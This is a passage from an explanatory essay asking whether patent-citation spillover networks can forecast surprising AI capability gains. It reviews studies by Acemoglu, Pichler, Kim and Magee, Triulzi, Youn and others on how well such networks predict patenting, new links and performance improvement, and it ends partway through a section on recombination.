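# Can technology spillover networks help anticipate surprising AI capability gains?

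## What is a technology spillover network, and what would it have to predict?

A technology spillover network is a map of how fields of research and technology draw on one another's knowledge. Economists build these maps mainly from patent records and use them to forecast where invention will speed up or slow down. Artificial intelligence (AI) seems a natural field in which to try this, because methods developed for one task can be adapted to others. In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, a program design for translating text. Within about four years, other researchers had adapted it to recognise images and predict the shapes of proteins. A good map might have given a biologist in 2017 a reason to read about machine translation.

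### Fields, links and weights

In economics, a knowledge spillover occurs when research paid for by one party makes it easier for others to innovate. Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Fogarty, in *Knowledge Spillovers and Patent Citations*, attribute this to knowledge being "non-rival", meaning that one firm can use an idea without leaving less of it for others.

In a technology spillover network, each node is a field of technology or research, such as speech recognition or organic chemistry. A link between two nodes means that one field builds on knowledge from the other. The field that supplies the knowledge is upstream, and the other is downstream. Two fields can each supply the other, usually in unequal amounts. *Innovation Network* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr, 2016) mapped 1.8 million US patents and found that patents on computer peripherals drew more on computer communications than the reverse.

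Each link also has a weight, which measures how much the downstream field depends on the upstream one. Acemoglu and colleagues compute it as a share. They take all the citations that a field's patents make to patents in other fields, and ask what fraction goes to the upstream field in question. Suppose that patents on nuclear and X-ray technology cite 1,000 patents from outside their own field, and that 250 of those concern electrical measuring and testing. The link then has a weight of 0.25, which is roughly what Acemoglu and colleagues found for this pair before 1995. The weights of all the links that feed one field add up to 1. (A citation points backwards, from the newer patent to the older one, while the knowledge moves forwards, so arrows in published diagrams can run either way.)

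Anyone building a spillover network has to decide how finely to divide technology. Acemoglu and colleagues could choose among 6 categories, 36 subcategories or 484 classes in the US patent office's scheme. *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics* (Pichler, Lafond and Farmer, 2020) uses a newer scheme with about 650 fields. Both schemes are coarse by the standards of AI research. The newer one has separate codes for speech recognition and image recognition, but a single code for all neural networks, including transformers.

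Most citations are from a field to itself. Acemoglu and colleagues leave these out of one version of their network because a field's past and future progress may share a cause, such as a rise in government funding, and the effect of that cause could be mistaken for a knowledge flow. Pichler and colleagues keep these citations, so a field can be its own main supplier.

The resulting map is sparse and slow to change. In the data of Acemoglu and colleagues, a typical patent class draws 80% of its citations from its top 20 upstream classes, out of several hundred. Link weights correlate at above 0.9 from one decade to the next, and at above 0.8 over twenty years. Old citations are usable for forecasting only because the map is this stable. But a map that hardly changes in ten years holds little information about connections that nobody has made yet, so it may be less useful for anticipating surprises.

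### What counts as evidence of a link

Nobody can watch knowledge move from one field to another. Researchers infer the movement from traces, and every kind of trace leaves something out.

Patent citations are the usual choice because they are plentiful and go back decades. Their weakness is that inventors do not control them, because the patent examiner, who decides whether to grant the patent, also searches for earlier inventions and adds references to them. Alcácer, Gittelman and Sampat (2009), in *Applicant and examiner citations in U.S. patents*, looked at every US patent granted from 2001 to 2003 and found that examiners had added 63% of the citations on the average patent, and all of them on 40% of patents. The examiners' share was higher in electronics, communications and computer-related fields, which include most AI patents.

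This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know whether one firm learned from another. It seems less serious for a map of whole fields, because examiners cite older patents that are technically close to the new invention, and millions of these citations still show which fields are related. But showing that two fields are related is weaker than showing that knowledge flows between them. If inventors downstream never knew of the upstream work, there is less reason to expect a burst of progress upstream to help them.

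Citations in the body of a patent, where the applicant describes the invention, may trace knowledge flows better than those on the front page. In *Beyond the front page*, Verluise, Cristelli and colleagues (2025) collected 49.5 million of these in-text citations and surveyed patent attorneys about where citations come from. The attorneys judged an in-text citation 19 to 44 percent more likely to come from the inventor than a front-page citation supplied under the applicant's name. Most studies use front-page citations, but only about a quarter of in-text citations also appear there. A map built from the front page therefore omits most of the references that inventors are most likely to have chosen themselves.

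Some knowledge never reaches a patent. *Lens or Prism?* (Roach and Cohen, 2012) compared the citations in the patents of 676 industrial research labs with survey responses from the labs' managers about their use of research from universities and government labs. It distinguishes "errors of omission", where knowledge flowed but no citation records it, from "errors of commission", where a citation reflects something other than a flow, such as a firm's wish to protect its patent against a court challenge. The omissions included knowledge that came through consulting and joint projects with academics, and knowledge that firms used in their own basic research. Knowledge gained through consulting is close to what scholars call tacit skill, which people pass on by working together and seldom write down. Much of the craft of building large AI systems is probably tacit too.

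For AI, citations between research papers look more promising than patents. Researchers publish much of their work at conferences, and *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counted 12,026 papers at the leading AI conferences in 2024, up from 1,206 in 2014. No examiner adds references to a paper. However, authors do cite out of courtesy or habit, and citations can only trace work that people publish.

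That gap has widened at the frontier. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) reports that companies produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code or dataset size for several of their most resource-intensive systems. People also change what they produce when they change employers. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* describes research that followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. Those who moved permanently from universities to industry then wrote 65% fewer papers a year and filed 530% more patents. The rise in patents must start from a low base, since the move made them only 6 percentage points more likely to patent at all. Even so, a map built from these researchers' papers would show the opposite trend to one built from their patents.

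Papers that test AI systems also lag behind the best systems available. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of 18,574 academic papers, found that from mid-2023 on, the models in the papers scored lower on a capability index than the best available models.

Concept networks offer a different kind of evidence. Their nodes are ideas or methods, and two nodes are linked once a paper has used them together. These networks can be much more detailed than a patent classification, enough to distinguish one training method from another. But the links have no direction, so they don't show which idea supplied the useful part. They also don't show whether the combination worked. The network depends on vocabulary too, because an idea with two names becomes two nodes.

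*Technology networks* (2017) traces spillovers without citations. It links one field to another when patenting in the first precedes patenting in the second, in the same region, more often than chance would produce. A common cause could create the same pattern by driving both fields in turn. *A new mapping of technological interdependence* (2023) lists expert surveys, technology licences, trade and purchases of capital goods as other sources of evidence. None of these reveals a company's unpublished work, except perhaps a survey that the company agrees to answer.

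### Models, training, scale and benchmarks

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer runs the model on many examples and adjusts the parameters step by step to bring the model's output closer to the desired output. Scale is the number of parameters and examples, and the amount of computing power, used in training.

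AI models have generally improved with scale, but better data can also improve them. Stanford HAI notes that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an openly documented model, matched xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters because its data was more carefully selected and cleaned.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which developers and outside researchers score AI systems, for example a few hundred mathematics problems with known answers. A capability is a kind of task that a system can do, and benchmark scores are the usual, though imperfect, evidence for it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. It adds that developers often find it hard to predict which new capabilities a model will acquire.

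### Activity, combination and capability

A forecast based on a spillover network could have any of three targets, and much confusion comes from treating them as one.

Activity is how much work a field produces, usually counted in patents or papers. Forecasts of activity estimate what a downstream field will produce next by multiplying the recent output of its upstream fields by the weights of the links. In an example from Acemoglu and colleagues, patents on chemical coatings and patents on nuclear and X-ray technology appeared at similar rates from 1975 to 1984. Over the following decade, the main upstream supplier of the coatings field grew much faster than electrical measuring and testing, the main supplier of the nuclear and X-ray field. After 1995, coatings grew at twice the rate of nuclear and X-ray technology. One pair of fields proves little, but the example shows that this kind of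 forecast is about quantities of patents.

Predicting combination means predicting which ideas people will join. The forecaster takes pairs of nodes with no link, or a weak one, and predicts which will become connected, a task known as link prediction. Kim and Magee (2017), in *Dynamic patterns of knowledge flows across technological domains*, tried a version of this on patent citations among 29 technological domains. Their predictions succeeded overall, and they conclude that knowledge flows tend to increase mostly between domains that already have a link. This result is encouraging for the method, but less so for its use in predicting unexpected combinations.

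Capability is what AI systems can do. A capability forecast would be a prediction that a model will reach a particular score on a particular benchmark, or carry out some task in the world, by a particular date.

Success in predicting one of these targets does not establish success in predicting another. A field can double its output of papers through minor variations on a single method, so a correct forecast of activity may be no help in predicting combinations. The tenfold growth in conference papers since 2014 also doesn't measure how much more capable AI systems became. Even when a forecast correctly identifies a new combination, the combined method may not work, and most new pairings of ideas presumably achieve little. A capability can also arrive without a new combination, because a company trained a familiar design at greater scale or on better data, and some capabilities stay near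 zero in weaker models and then appear abruptly in stronger ones.

Acemoglu and colleagues note a related limit of their work. Their data cover all patents, which they regard as normal or regular innovation, and they leave to later research whether "large leaps" follow the same pattern. Surprising AI gains are, more or less by definition, candidates for such leaps.

### Surprise and useful warning

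A surprise here means an outcome that had a low probability in forecasts recorded beforehand, or one that arrived well ahead of the trend. The forecasts have to be recorded beforehand because later memories of what was expected are poor evidence. After a breakthrough, some people recall having expected it and others recall widespread surprise.

On this definition, surprise depends on the forecast as well as the event, so a modest gain can be more surprising than a huge one that everyone expected. A single surprise does not show that the forecasters were bad. If they accurately give a 5% chance to each of twenty events, about one of the twenty should happen. Many such events, well above that rate, would suggest a blind spot.

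The definition also means that a network must be compared with a baseline forecast, which is the prediction people would make without the network by continuing a trend or taking the median answer of a group of experts. A network that predicts only what the baseline forecast already predicted doesn't help anticipate surprises, however accurate it is.

A warning must name a capability to be useful in practice. People could prepare if they were told that "advances in automated proof-checking will let models find security flaws in widely used software", especially if the warning included a benchmark and a score. They couldn't do much with "progress in computer communications will benefit computer peripherals". Patent classes are mostly too broad to produce warnings that name a capability, and concept networks come closer.

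The warning has to come early enough for someone to act on it, which is harder with patent data because patents take years to review. Acemoglu and colleagues had records of patents granted up to 2009 but used only applications filed by 2004, to allow five years for the patent office to finish its reviews. A forecaster who relied on granted patents today would have incomplete data for the last few years, during which AI companies have replaced their leading models several times. The US patent office has published applications before granting them since November 2000, which shortens the delay but doesn't remove it.

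The warning needs a probability, because without one nobody can weigh it against other concerns or check afterwards how good the forecaster was.

Finally, the rate of false alarms has to be tolerable, which is the hardest condition to meet because surprising gains are rare. Suppose a network covers 1,000 pairings of an upstream advance with a downstream capability, and 10 of them will lead to a surprising gain within two years. Suppose also that a good method flags 8 of those 10 and wrongly flags only 5% of the other 990. It would issue about 58 warnings, of which 8, or roughly one in seven, would be right. Whether that is acceptable depends on what people do in response. If a warning leads a laboratory to run an extra test that takes a few days, six wasted tests for each useful one may be worthwhile. If it leads a government to delay a product's release, the same rate of false alarms would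 probably discredit the system within a year.

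## How well do patent networks forecast progress in other fields?

Patent networks can improve forecasts of how many patents a field will produce, but the improvement over a simple trend is uneven and probably due partly to causes that neighbouring fields share. There is less evidence about how well they forecast the performance of the technologies themselves. A field's position in the citation network seems to be a fair guide to how fast its technology improves over the long run, but not to when that improvement will speed up.

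### Upstream growth and later patenting

Acemoglu and colleagues mapped patent citations from 1975–1994 and tested whether the map could predict how many patents inventors in each field would apply for in each year from 1995 to 2004.

For every pair of fields, they calculated how often the downstream field cites a typical upstream patent in each of the ten years after filing. They then multiplied those rates by the number of patents each upstream field had recently filed, and added up the results across upstream fields and filing years. Suppose an upstream field filed 1,000 patents in 1990, and in the older data the downstream field made 0.02 citations to a typical upstream patent seven years after filing. Those patents would add 20 to the downstream field's expected total for 1997. The sum leaves out upstream patents less than a year old, so the prediction for 1997 uses nothing filed in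 1997.

Across 36 broad subcategories, 10% more expected patenting was associated with 8% more actual patenting, and the predictions accounted for about 55% of the variation in actual patenting. These figures make the method look better than it is, because large fields tend to stay large regardless of patenting in neighbouring fields. Pichler and colleagues note that patenting levels are persistent and therefore easy to predict.

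It is harder to predict whether a field will patent more than its own usual rate after the fields it builds on have done so. When Acemoglu and colleagues tested this by removing each field's long-run average and each year's overall level of patenting, the share of variation that the predictions explained fell to 14%. In the 36 subcategories, 10% more expected patenting still went with about 8.5% more actual patenting, but in 353 narrower patent classes it went with only 3–4% more. This drop matters for AI because a useful warning has to be about a narrow area.

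A further test compared the classes' total patents over 1995–2004, holding constant how much each had patented in the previous decade. Expected patenting that was 10% higher was associated with 3.5% more actual patenting. Among classes in the same subcategory, the figure fell to about 2%.

Acemoglu and colleagues also tested whether growth in downstream fields predicts patenting upstream. If the network recorded only which fields boom together, this ought to work about as well as predicting in the other direction. Their VoxEU column reports that upstream innovation predicts downstream patenting "but not the reverse", which is the best evidence in the study that something passes from upstream fields to downstream ones.

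Spillovers seem to occur mainly between closely related fields. Acemoglu and colleagues found that the ten most important upstream patent classes had a clear effect on a downstream class, but they detected no effect from the next ten or any beyond those. They also split the upstream fields by the patent office's six broad categories, one of which covers computers and communications and another drugs and medicine. Upstream growth predicted downstream patenting when both classes were in the same category, but the estimated effect was almost exactly zero when they were in different ones. The split is crude, as the researchers acknowledge, and could have missed a small effect. But a jump from machine translation to protein structure crosses this kind of boundary, and the study offers no evidence that a patent network would have predicted it.

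Knowledge also crosses those boundaries slowly. One year after an invention, 81% of the patents citing it come from the same broad category, and after ten years 75% still do.

Two features of the study limit what a forecaster can learn from it. First, the results hold when any single subcategory is removed, but only if at least some of the computer and communications fields are kept. Spillovers may be unusually strong in computing, which would be encouraging for AI, or much of the pattern may come from the internet boom of the late 1990s, which lifted many related fields within a few years. Second, the researchers built the map from earlier data but estimated the strength of the effect from the same years they were predicting. Their results show that a relationship existed, but not that someone could have used it in 1994 to make accurate forecasts.

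### How growth spreads in the model

Pichler and colleagues made such forecasts, and they attempted the harder task of predicting growth rates. Their data cover 9.8 million US patents from 1836 to 2017.

Linked fields tended to grow at similar rates. Over one, five and ten years, a field's growth was clearly correlated with the average growth of the fields it cites, weighted by its citations. The correlation was around zero in 1,000 randomly rewired versions of the network, in which each field kept the same set of link weights but was linked to arbitrary partners.

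In their model, the link weights form a table, W. Each row holds one field's citation shares, including the share that goes to its own patents. The table is "row-normalised", meaning each row adds up to 1.

New knowledge then appears in field i at the rate

dKᵢ/dt = θᵢ × Rᵢ^α × (K₁^(βWᵢ₁) × K₂^(βWᵢ₂) × … )

Kᵢ is the field's stock of knowledge, which the researchers measure by its cumulative patents, and dKᵢ/dt is how fast that stock is growing. Rᵢ is research effort, and θᵢ reflects how easily the field turns effort into results. The exponent α is the percentage gain in new knowledge from 1% more effort. β is the percentage gain when all the stocks that the field draws on are 1% larger, and the weights in W divide that gain among the supplier fields. If β is 0.5 and a supplier has a weight of 0.3, then a 10% increase in that supplier's stock raises the field's output of new knowledge by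 about 1.5%.

Now suppose that research effort in each field grows at a constant yearly rate, λᵢ. In the long run, the model settles into a steady state in which each stock of knowledge also grows at a constant rate, gᵢ. That rate is

gᵢ = αλᵢ + β × (the average growth of the field's suppliers, weighted by row i of W)

The αλᵢ term comes from the field's own effort and the rest comes from its suppliers. Each field's growth depends on the growth of others, so the equations have to be solved together. The solution for all fields at once is

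g* = α(I − βW)⁻¹λ

where λ is the list of research growth rates, g* is the list of resulting knowledge growth rates, I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere), and the exponent −1 means a matrix inverse. The inverse equals the sum I + βW + β²W² + …, which has a simple reading. It counts a field's own research, then its suppliers' research, then the research of its suppliers' suppliers, and multiplies by another β at each step. As long as β is below 1, distant contributions fade and the sum is finite.

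Pichler and colleagues illustrate this with two fields, which can be called A and B. Both α and β are 0.5, and each field draws half its knowledge from itself and half from the other, so every weight is 0.5. Research effort grows at 2% a year in A and 5% in B. The steady-state equations are then

g(A) = 1% + 0.25 × (g(A) + g(B))

g(B) = 2.5% + 0.25 × (g(A) + g(B))

Adding them shows that the growth rates sum to 7%, so A grows at 2.75% and B at 4.25%. With the same α and β but no links, A would have grown at 2% and B at 5%. The link therefore raises growth in the field with the faster-growing neighbour and lowers it in the other.

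If the growth of research effort in A doubles to 4%, A's growth rises to 4.25%, while B's rises only from 4.25% to 4.75%. Each extra percentage point of research growth in A adds a quarter of a point to B's growth, even if A's research is already growing at 20% a year. A burst of research upstream can therefore make a downstream field grow somewhat faster in this model, but it can't make that field suddenly able to do something new. To produce such a jump, a model would need some kind of threshold, such as a task that fails until every component works.

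When Pichler and colleagues fitted the model to the patent record, they estimated β at 0.85 for one-year growth rates and 0.94 for ten-year rates, much higher than in the example. Values this close to 1 imply that effects keep spreading through the network for a long time. If research growth rose by the same amount in every field, the total effect would be 1/(1 − β) times the direct effect, which is 2 times when β is 0.5 and about 17 times when β is 0.94. Such high values would also make the full model unreliable for forecasting, because an error in β of 0.03, from 0.94 to 0.97, would double the multiplier to about 33. The researchers therefore cut the sum off after three steps in their forecasts.

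The fitted model implies, oddly, that in five fields, including multipurpose hand tools and emergency protective circuits, extra research in some other field would raise growth more than extra research in the field itself. All five rely heavily on the patent class for diagnosis, surgery and identification. The result is conceivable for hand tools, which share mechanisms with surgical instruments, but harder to believe for the circuits. A large citation share need not mean that one field's progress depends on another's.

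### The forecasts from 2002

For the main test, Pichler and colleagues estimated the model on patents from 1947 to 2002 and forecast each field's patenting for each year from 2003 to 2017. They compared its forecasts with those of an ARIMA model, a standard statistical method that extends a series from its own past values and past errors. They tuned the ARIMA model separately for each field, which made it a strong baseline.

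The network model's gain is the baseline's percentage error minus the network model's. Suppose a field produced 1,000 patents in some year, and the baseline predicted 1,600 while the network model predicted 1,400. The errors are 60% and 40%, so the gain is 20 percentage points. The error fell by a third, so it would be wrong to call the forecast 20% more accurate.

The researchers tested the model in two ways. In one, it predicted each field's growth from the true future growth of its neighbours. In the other, it used only information available in 2002.

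| Result for 2003–2017, from Pichler and colleagues | Neighbours' future growth known | Neighbours' future growth not known |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain over the baseline, in percentage points of error | 28 | 20 |
| Fields where the network model did better on average | 86% | 63% |
| Fields where it was significantly better | 69% | 41% |
| Fields where it was significantly worse | 6% | 18% |

Only the right-hand column describes a forecast that someone could have made. The average gain of 20 points is substantial, and the model beat the baseline on average in every one of the 15 years. But it did worse than the baseline in more than a third of the fields, and significantly worse in nearly a fifth. Someone worried about a specific AI capability would need a forecast for one particular field, and could not count on the model to improve it.

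The 20-point average may also overstate the network model's advantage. A forecast of patent numbers can be too low by at most 100% but too high by any amount, so a few fields where the baseline extended a boom far into the future could account for much of the gain. Pichler and colleagues acknowledge that average percentage errors tend to favour low forecasts, and they used medians to tune the models for that reason, but the 20-point figure is an average. Cutting off the network sum after three steps probably lowers the network model's forecasts, which would help it on this measure. The share of fields with better forecasts is less sensitive to this problem, and using medians over time changes it only from 63% to 62%.

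A more basic problem for early warning is that the realistic version of the model relies on long-standing differences between fields. It combines the citation shares with an estimate of each field's own contribution to its growth, which the researchers take from the whole period since 1947. A burst of upstream patenting in 2001 would hardly alter that estimate. The forecast can show that a field whose suppliers usually grow fast is likely to grow fast itself over the next 15 years, but not that a new surge upstream signals a surge downstream. The predictions of Acemoglu and colleagues are closer to a warning system because they respond to recent upstream patents, but that study did not include a true forecasting test. Neither study tested a network that responds to recent patenting in real time against a good baseline.

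### Spillovers or a shared cause

Two fields that cite each other can grow together without either helping the other. *Technology networks* raised a version of this problem, which affects every study that uses patents. Companies in neighbouring fields sell to the same industries, hire the same kinds of engineers and apply to the same government programmes. When investment in electric cars surges, patents on batteries, motors and power electronics all increase. These fields also cite one another, so a statistical model will tend to attribute growth caused by the investment to the links between them.

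Changes in patent law can do the same thing. *A new mapping of technological interdependence* recounts how US Supreme Court decisions gradually widened what inventors could patent to include, for example, software and business methods. A ruling of that kind would raise patent counts in many computing fields within a few years, even if nobody in them had learned anything from a neighbouring field.

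The usual precautions only partly rule out shared causes. Removing each year's average takes out a shock that hits all fields equally, but not one that hits a cluster of related fields. The random rewiring by Pichler and colleagues shows that the real links contain information, but it can't distinguish knowledge flows from shared causes because it destroys both. The direction test by Acemoglu and colleagues is more convincing, since a cause that lifted supplier and user together should make each a good predictor of the other. Even so, a shared cause could reach suppliers first. New demand for a finished product may show up in patents on components before patents on the product, which would look like a spillover from upstream.

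*A new mapping of technological interdependence* (Fronzetti Colladon, Guardabascio and Venturini) links 128 fields by the similarity of the wording in 6.5 million patent abstracts and compares these links with citation links. It measures innovation by counting patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. A 1% increase in innovation in fields with similar wording was associated with a 0.54% increase in the field itself, compared with 0.11% for fields linked by citations. After controlling for each field's past patenting, the number of inventors its firms used and the number of active firms, these figures fell to 0.12% and 0.009%, a drop of more than 90% for citation links.

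That nine-tenths fall may overstate how much of the apparent spillover was false, because a field's past patents may themselves partly result from earlier spillovers. Correcting for them would then remove some of the effect the correction was meant to isolate. The true effect may lie between the two sets of figures, but the range is wide. The comparison also suggests that citations miss connections that the text of patents reveals. However, text similarity is symmetric, so text-based links cannot show which field is upstream.

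The same researchers looked at what happened in a field after the year in which innovation in its neighbours rose most sharply. They found no systematic response over 1976–2021 as a whole, but from 1995 onwards they found one that appeared within five years and then faded. This is some evidence that a sudden advance in neighbouring fields is followed by more innovation, at least in recent decades.

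How much a shared cause matters depends on how the forecast is used. Someone forecasting how many patents a field will file next year may not care why its neighbours' growth is informative, provided the pattern continues. But someone warning about AI reasons from a particular upstream advance to a change downstream. If the two fields grew together in the past only because the same investors funded both, a technical breakthrough in one gives no reason to expect anything in the other. This objection applies most strongly to the version of Pichler and colleagues' test that used neighbours' future growth, because growth in the same years would reflect any shock the fields had in common.

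### New fields and new links

A patent network can forecast progress only in the fields it already includes. Pichler and colleagues list as a limitation that they ignored the emergence of breakthrough technologies by keeping the network's set of nodes fixed. A forecast for 2003–2017 can show faster growth in an existing computing class, but not the need for a new one.

Their test was also easier than a real forecast because they sorted all patents, old and new, with the latest classification. Patent offices introduced that scheme only in 2013, a decade into the period the model was predicting, and they design and revise such schemes partly to accommodate technologies that have become important. A forecaster in 2002 would have had to use older categories, in which some of the fields that later mattered were scattered or missing.

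New links between existing fields are less of a problem in principle, since a forecaster can list the possible pairs. Kim and Magee tried to predict such links among their 29 technological domains, which include batteries, solar power, integrated circuits and genome sequencing. They divided 1976–2013 into eight periods of four or five years, and in each period tried to predict which links would be strong in the next. They called a link strong if patents in the two domains cited each other more often than expected by chance.

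Their best method was the Katz metric, which adds up all the paths between two domains and gives long paths much less weight than short ones. About 80% of the links it predicted to be strong were strong, and it found about 70% of the strong links. But simply predicting that strong links would stay strong, which requires no network method, would have done nearly as well. Across the seven periods they predicted, there were 158 cases of a strong link, and in 107 of these the link had already been strong in the period before. This rule would therefore have found 68% of the strong links, and 77% of its predictions of a strong link would have been right.

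The Katz metric did best when Kim and Magee set it to ignore almost everything except the direct link, so the similarity is expected, and they acknowledge that the method is weak at predicting new links. Methods based on common neighbours did badly. For instance, cameras and LED lighting both had strong links with integrated circuits, so most of these methods predicted a strong link between cameras and LEDs, but the two domains did not cite each other at all in the next period. The study covered only 29 domains, so it doesn't rule out better results from finer maps, such as concept networks of AI papers, which have far more nodes.

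### From patent counts to performance

None of this evidence concerns how well technologies work. Performance is usually tracked by the yearly improvement rate, the average percentage by which a technology gets better each year at its main function. For a battery, this could be the yearly percentage increase in energy stored per kilogram. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, implies a rate of around 40% a year for integrated circuits.

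Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020), in *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, looked for features of patents that could predict how fast a technology's performance improves. They used 30 technologies whose performance other researchers had measured over long periods, and calculated various indicators from more than five million US patents. They adjusted the indicators for changes in patenting over time, since a raw citation count means something different in 1980 and in 2010. They then tested the indicators' reliability with Monte Carlo cross-validation, which involves repeatedly holding back a random selection of the technologies, fitting the relationship on the others and checking the predictions against those held back. This helps to rule out indicators that fit only a few technologies by chance.

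The best indicator was centrality, which roughly measures how many chains of citations in the network of all US patents run through a technology's patents. Centrality accounted for 64% of the variation in improvement rates among the 30 technologies, a correlation of 0.8.

This result is striking because it links the shape of a patent network to the performance of actual devices. A plausible explanation is that technologies in busy parts of the network can borrow improvements from many others. However, the sample has only 30 cases, and a standard calculation puts the true share of explained variation anywhere between about 40% and 80%. Testing on held-out technologies also shows only that the relationship carries over from some technologies to others, not that a change in a technology's centrality would have predicted a later change in its rate of improvement.

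Anuraag Singh, Giorgio Triulzi and Christopher Magee extended the method in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020). They used overlaps between the US and international classification schemes to sort US patents into 1,757 domains, each a group of inventions that achieve the same function using the same scientific knowledge. They then estimated each domain's improvement rate from its centrality, using the relationship found in the 30 measured technologies.

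According to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*, the 1,757 domains cover 97% of US patents, compared with less than 15% for the original 30. Estimated improvement rates range from 2% a year, for hair removal and wrinkle treatment, to 216% for a class of systems that exchange information through several channels. More than 80% of the domains improve by less than 25% a year, and those that outpace integrated circuits are mostly software and algorithms. The researchers also found that the number of patents in a domain was not a strong indicator of how fast it was improving. This seriously limits the patent-count forecasts described above, because even a perfect forecast of how much a field will patent would provide little information about how fast its technology will improve.

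The estimates for individual domains are rough, because a correlation of 0.8 leaves more than a third of the variation unexplained. Suppose true improvement rates typically differ from the average by a factor of 2.5. Knowing a domain's centrality would reduce the typical error to a factor of about 1.7, so an estimate of 25% a year would be compatible with a true rate of 14% or 43%. Over ten years, the lower rate multiplies performance by about 4 and the higher one by about 36.

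For more than 1,700 of the domains, moreover, there is no measured rate to compare with the estimate. Singh told MIT News that researchers have rarely, if ever, measured performance over long periods in some large fields, and gave software and clinical medicine as examples. The method therefore gives its highest estimates in the area where it is hardest to check, and AI falls within that area. (The researchers have also founded a company to develop the method, so they have a commercial interest in its success.)

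*Quantifying the progress of artificial intelligence subdomains using the patent citation network* applies the method to AI itself, estimating improvement rates for different branches of applied and industrial AI. It identifies rule-based machine learning, multi-task learning, meta-learning (methods that learn how to learn) and knowledge representation as important for future progress, particularly in deep learning. Multi-task learning looks like a good choice, since a single large language model now handles a great variety of tasks. Rule-based machine learning is harder to credit with much of the recent progress. An improvement rate for a branch of AI also does not show which tasks systems will become able to do, or when.

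The method treats each technology as improving at a constant percentage rate, with random ups and downs around that path. Centrality helps to estimate the path, which can improve the baseline forecast. But the network contains no information about when a large deviation will come or in which direction, so it cannot warn of a surprise.

A good baseline still helps us judge how surprising an advance is. If a system is twice as good as its trend predicted, it is about seven years ahead of schedule in a technology that improves by 10% a year, but only about two years ahead in one that improves by 40% a year.

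## Do surprising advances come from unusual combinations of ideas?

Patent networks are worst at predicting connections between previously unconnected fields, which is where many innovation researchers expect the largest advances. Their central idea is recombination, making something new by joining existing ideas, methods or components. Highly cited papers contain unusual combinations more often than other papers do, which partly supports this view. But unusual combinations also seem to fail more often, and researchers have mostly identified the important ones after they succeeded.

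### More combinations than anyone can test

*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) models the production of ideas on an agricultural research station that breeds new plants by crossing existing varieties. Every successful cross gives the breeders another variety to use, so the number of possible crosses grows much faster than the number of varieties. Ten ideas can make 45 pairs, and 100 can make 4,950. Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited by people's ability to turn an abundance of potential ideas into something usable, not by their ability to generate new ideas.

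*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* recounts Weitzman's own example, Thomas Edison's search for a light bulb filament. Edison tried thousands of materials in combination with the rest of the bulb. Listing candidates was presumably easy, and the effort went into testing them. A forecaster watching Edison might have said that some filament would probably work, but not which one or when Edison would find it.

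In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) models how much progress such a search produces. An idea is a recipe that either includes or leaves out each of N ingredients, so there are 2^N possible recipes. Twenty ingredients make about a million recipes, and adding one more ingredient doubles the number. Most are presumably worthless. The quality of each recipe is an independent random draw, and people use only the best one they have tested. After K tests, the chance that the next recipe beats all the earlier ones is about 1/K, whatever the distribution of quality.

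The size of the improvement depends on how rare excellent recipes are. If they are extremely rare, as in an exponential distribution, the twenty-first ingredient adds a million recipes but raises the expected quality of the best one by only about 5%. If they are less rare, as in the "fat-tailed" Pareto distribution, a new record often beats the old one by a large proportion. A rapid increase in possible combinations therefore need not produce sudden leaps. Jones thinks the exponential case fits history better, because the yearly flow of patents and publications has risen substantially, as it must if growth depends on many small ideas. This is indirect evidence about whole economies, and a single field such as AI could be different.

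### New combinations are common

In *Invention as a combinatorial process*, Youn, Strumsky and colleagues (2015) studied how US patents from 1790 to 2010 combined technologies. They used the patent office's roughly 161,000 technology codes, far more than the number of fields in a typical spillover network. One code, for example, covers the use of superconductors above 30 kelvin for measuring and testing. The researchers found that 77% of patents carry at least two codes. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had only one code, but that share has since fallen to about 12%.

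About 60% of patents introduced a combination of technology codes that no earlier patent had. But new codes appeared much more slowly after about 1870, so inventors seem to have mainly recombined existing technologies. Some of that slowdown may be an artefact, because the patent office applies new codes retroactively to older patents. A technology that examiners recognised only in 1990 can therefore appear in the data as a nineteenth-century one.

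More than half of all patents contain a new combination, so newness alone is nearly useless as a warning sign. The exact share is uncertain. Youn and colleagues found it roughly constant for almost two centuries, while Jones cites other work in which it rose from 50% in the 1800s to more than 75% in recent decades. By either estimate, a forecaster needs a way to tell unusual combinations from merely new ones.

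Most possible combinations never appear. The 161,000 codes could form about 13 billion pairs, more than 1,300 for every patent in the data that Pichler and colleagues used. Inventors also return to the same combinations far more often than a random search would. In an earlier version of the study, Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014) suggest several reasons, including that some inventions, such as an "espresso-making toothbrush", would be useless and that inventors have professional habits.

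That version also measured how far apart the combined technologies were. Among patents with several codes, about half now have all their codes in a single broad class, up from about 30% in the decades after the Second World War. Important inventions can also combine mostly related technologies. The patent on the recombinant DNA technique, which lets biologists join genetic material from different organisms, has 24 codes, 20 of them in the same class.

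*The double-edged sword of recombination* found that patents that start new topics tend to come from narrow search, while broader recombination is associated with economic value. Inventors who stay in a narrow area may get stuck in its assumptions, but they may also need to know the area closely to notice where a breakthrough is possible. Monitoring only links between distant fields would miss many of the patents that start new topics.

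### Lower averages and a wider spread

Fleming (2001), in *Recombinant uncertainty in technological search*, argued that inventors who experiment with unfamiliar components and combinations produce less useful inventions on average, but with more variable results. Fleming tested this on patent citations with a statistical model that estimates both a patent's expected number of citations and the spread around it. New combinations were indeed more variable. Contrary to the theory, heavy reuse of the same components eventually increased the spread as well.

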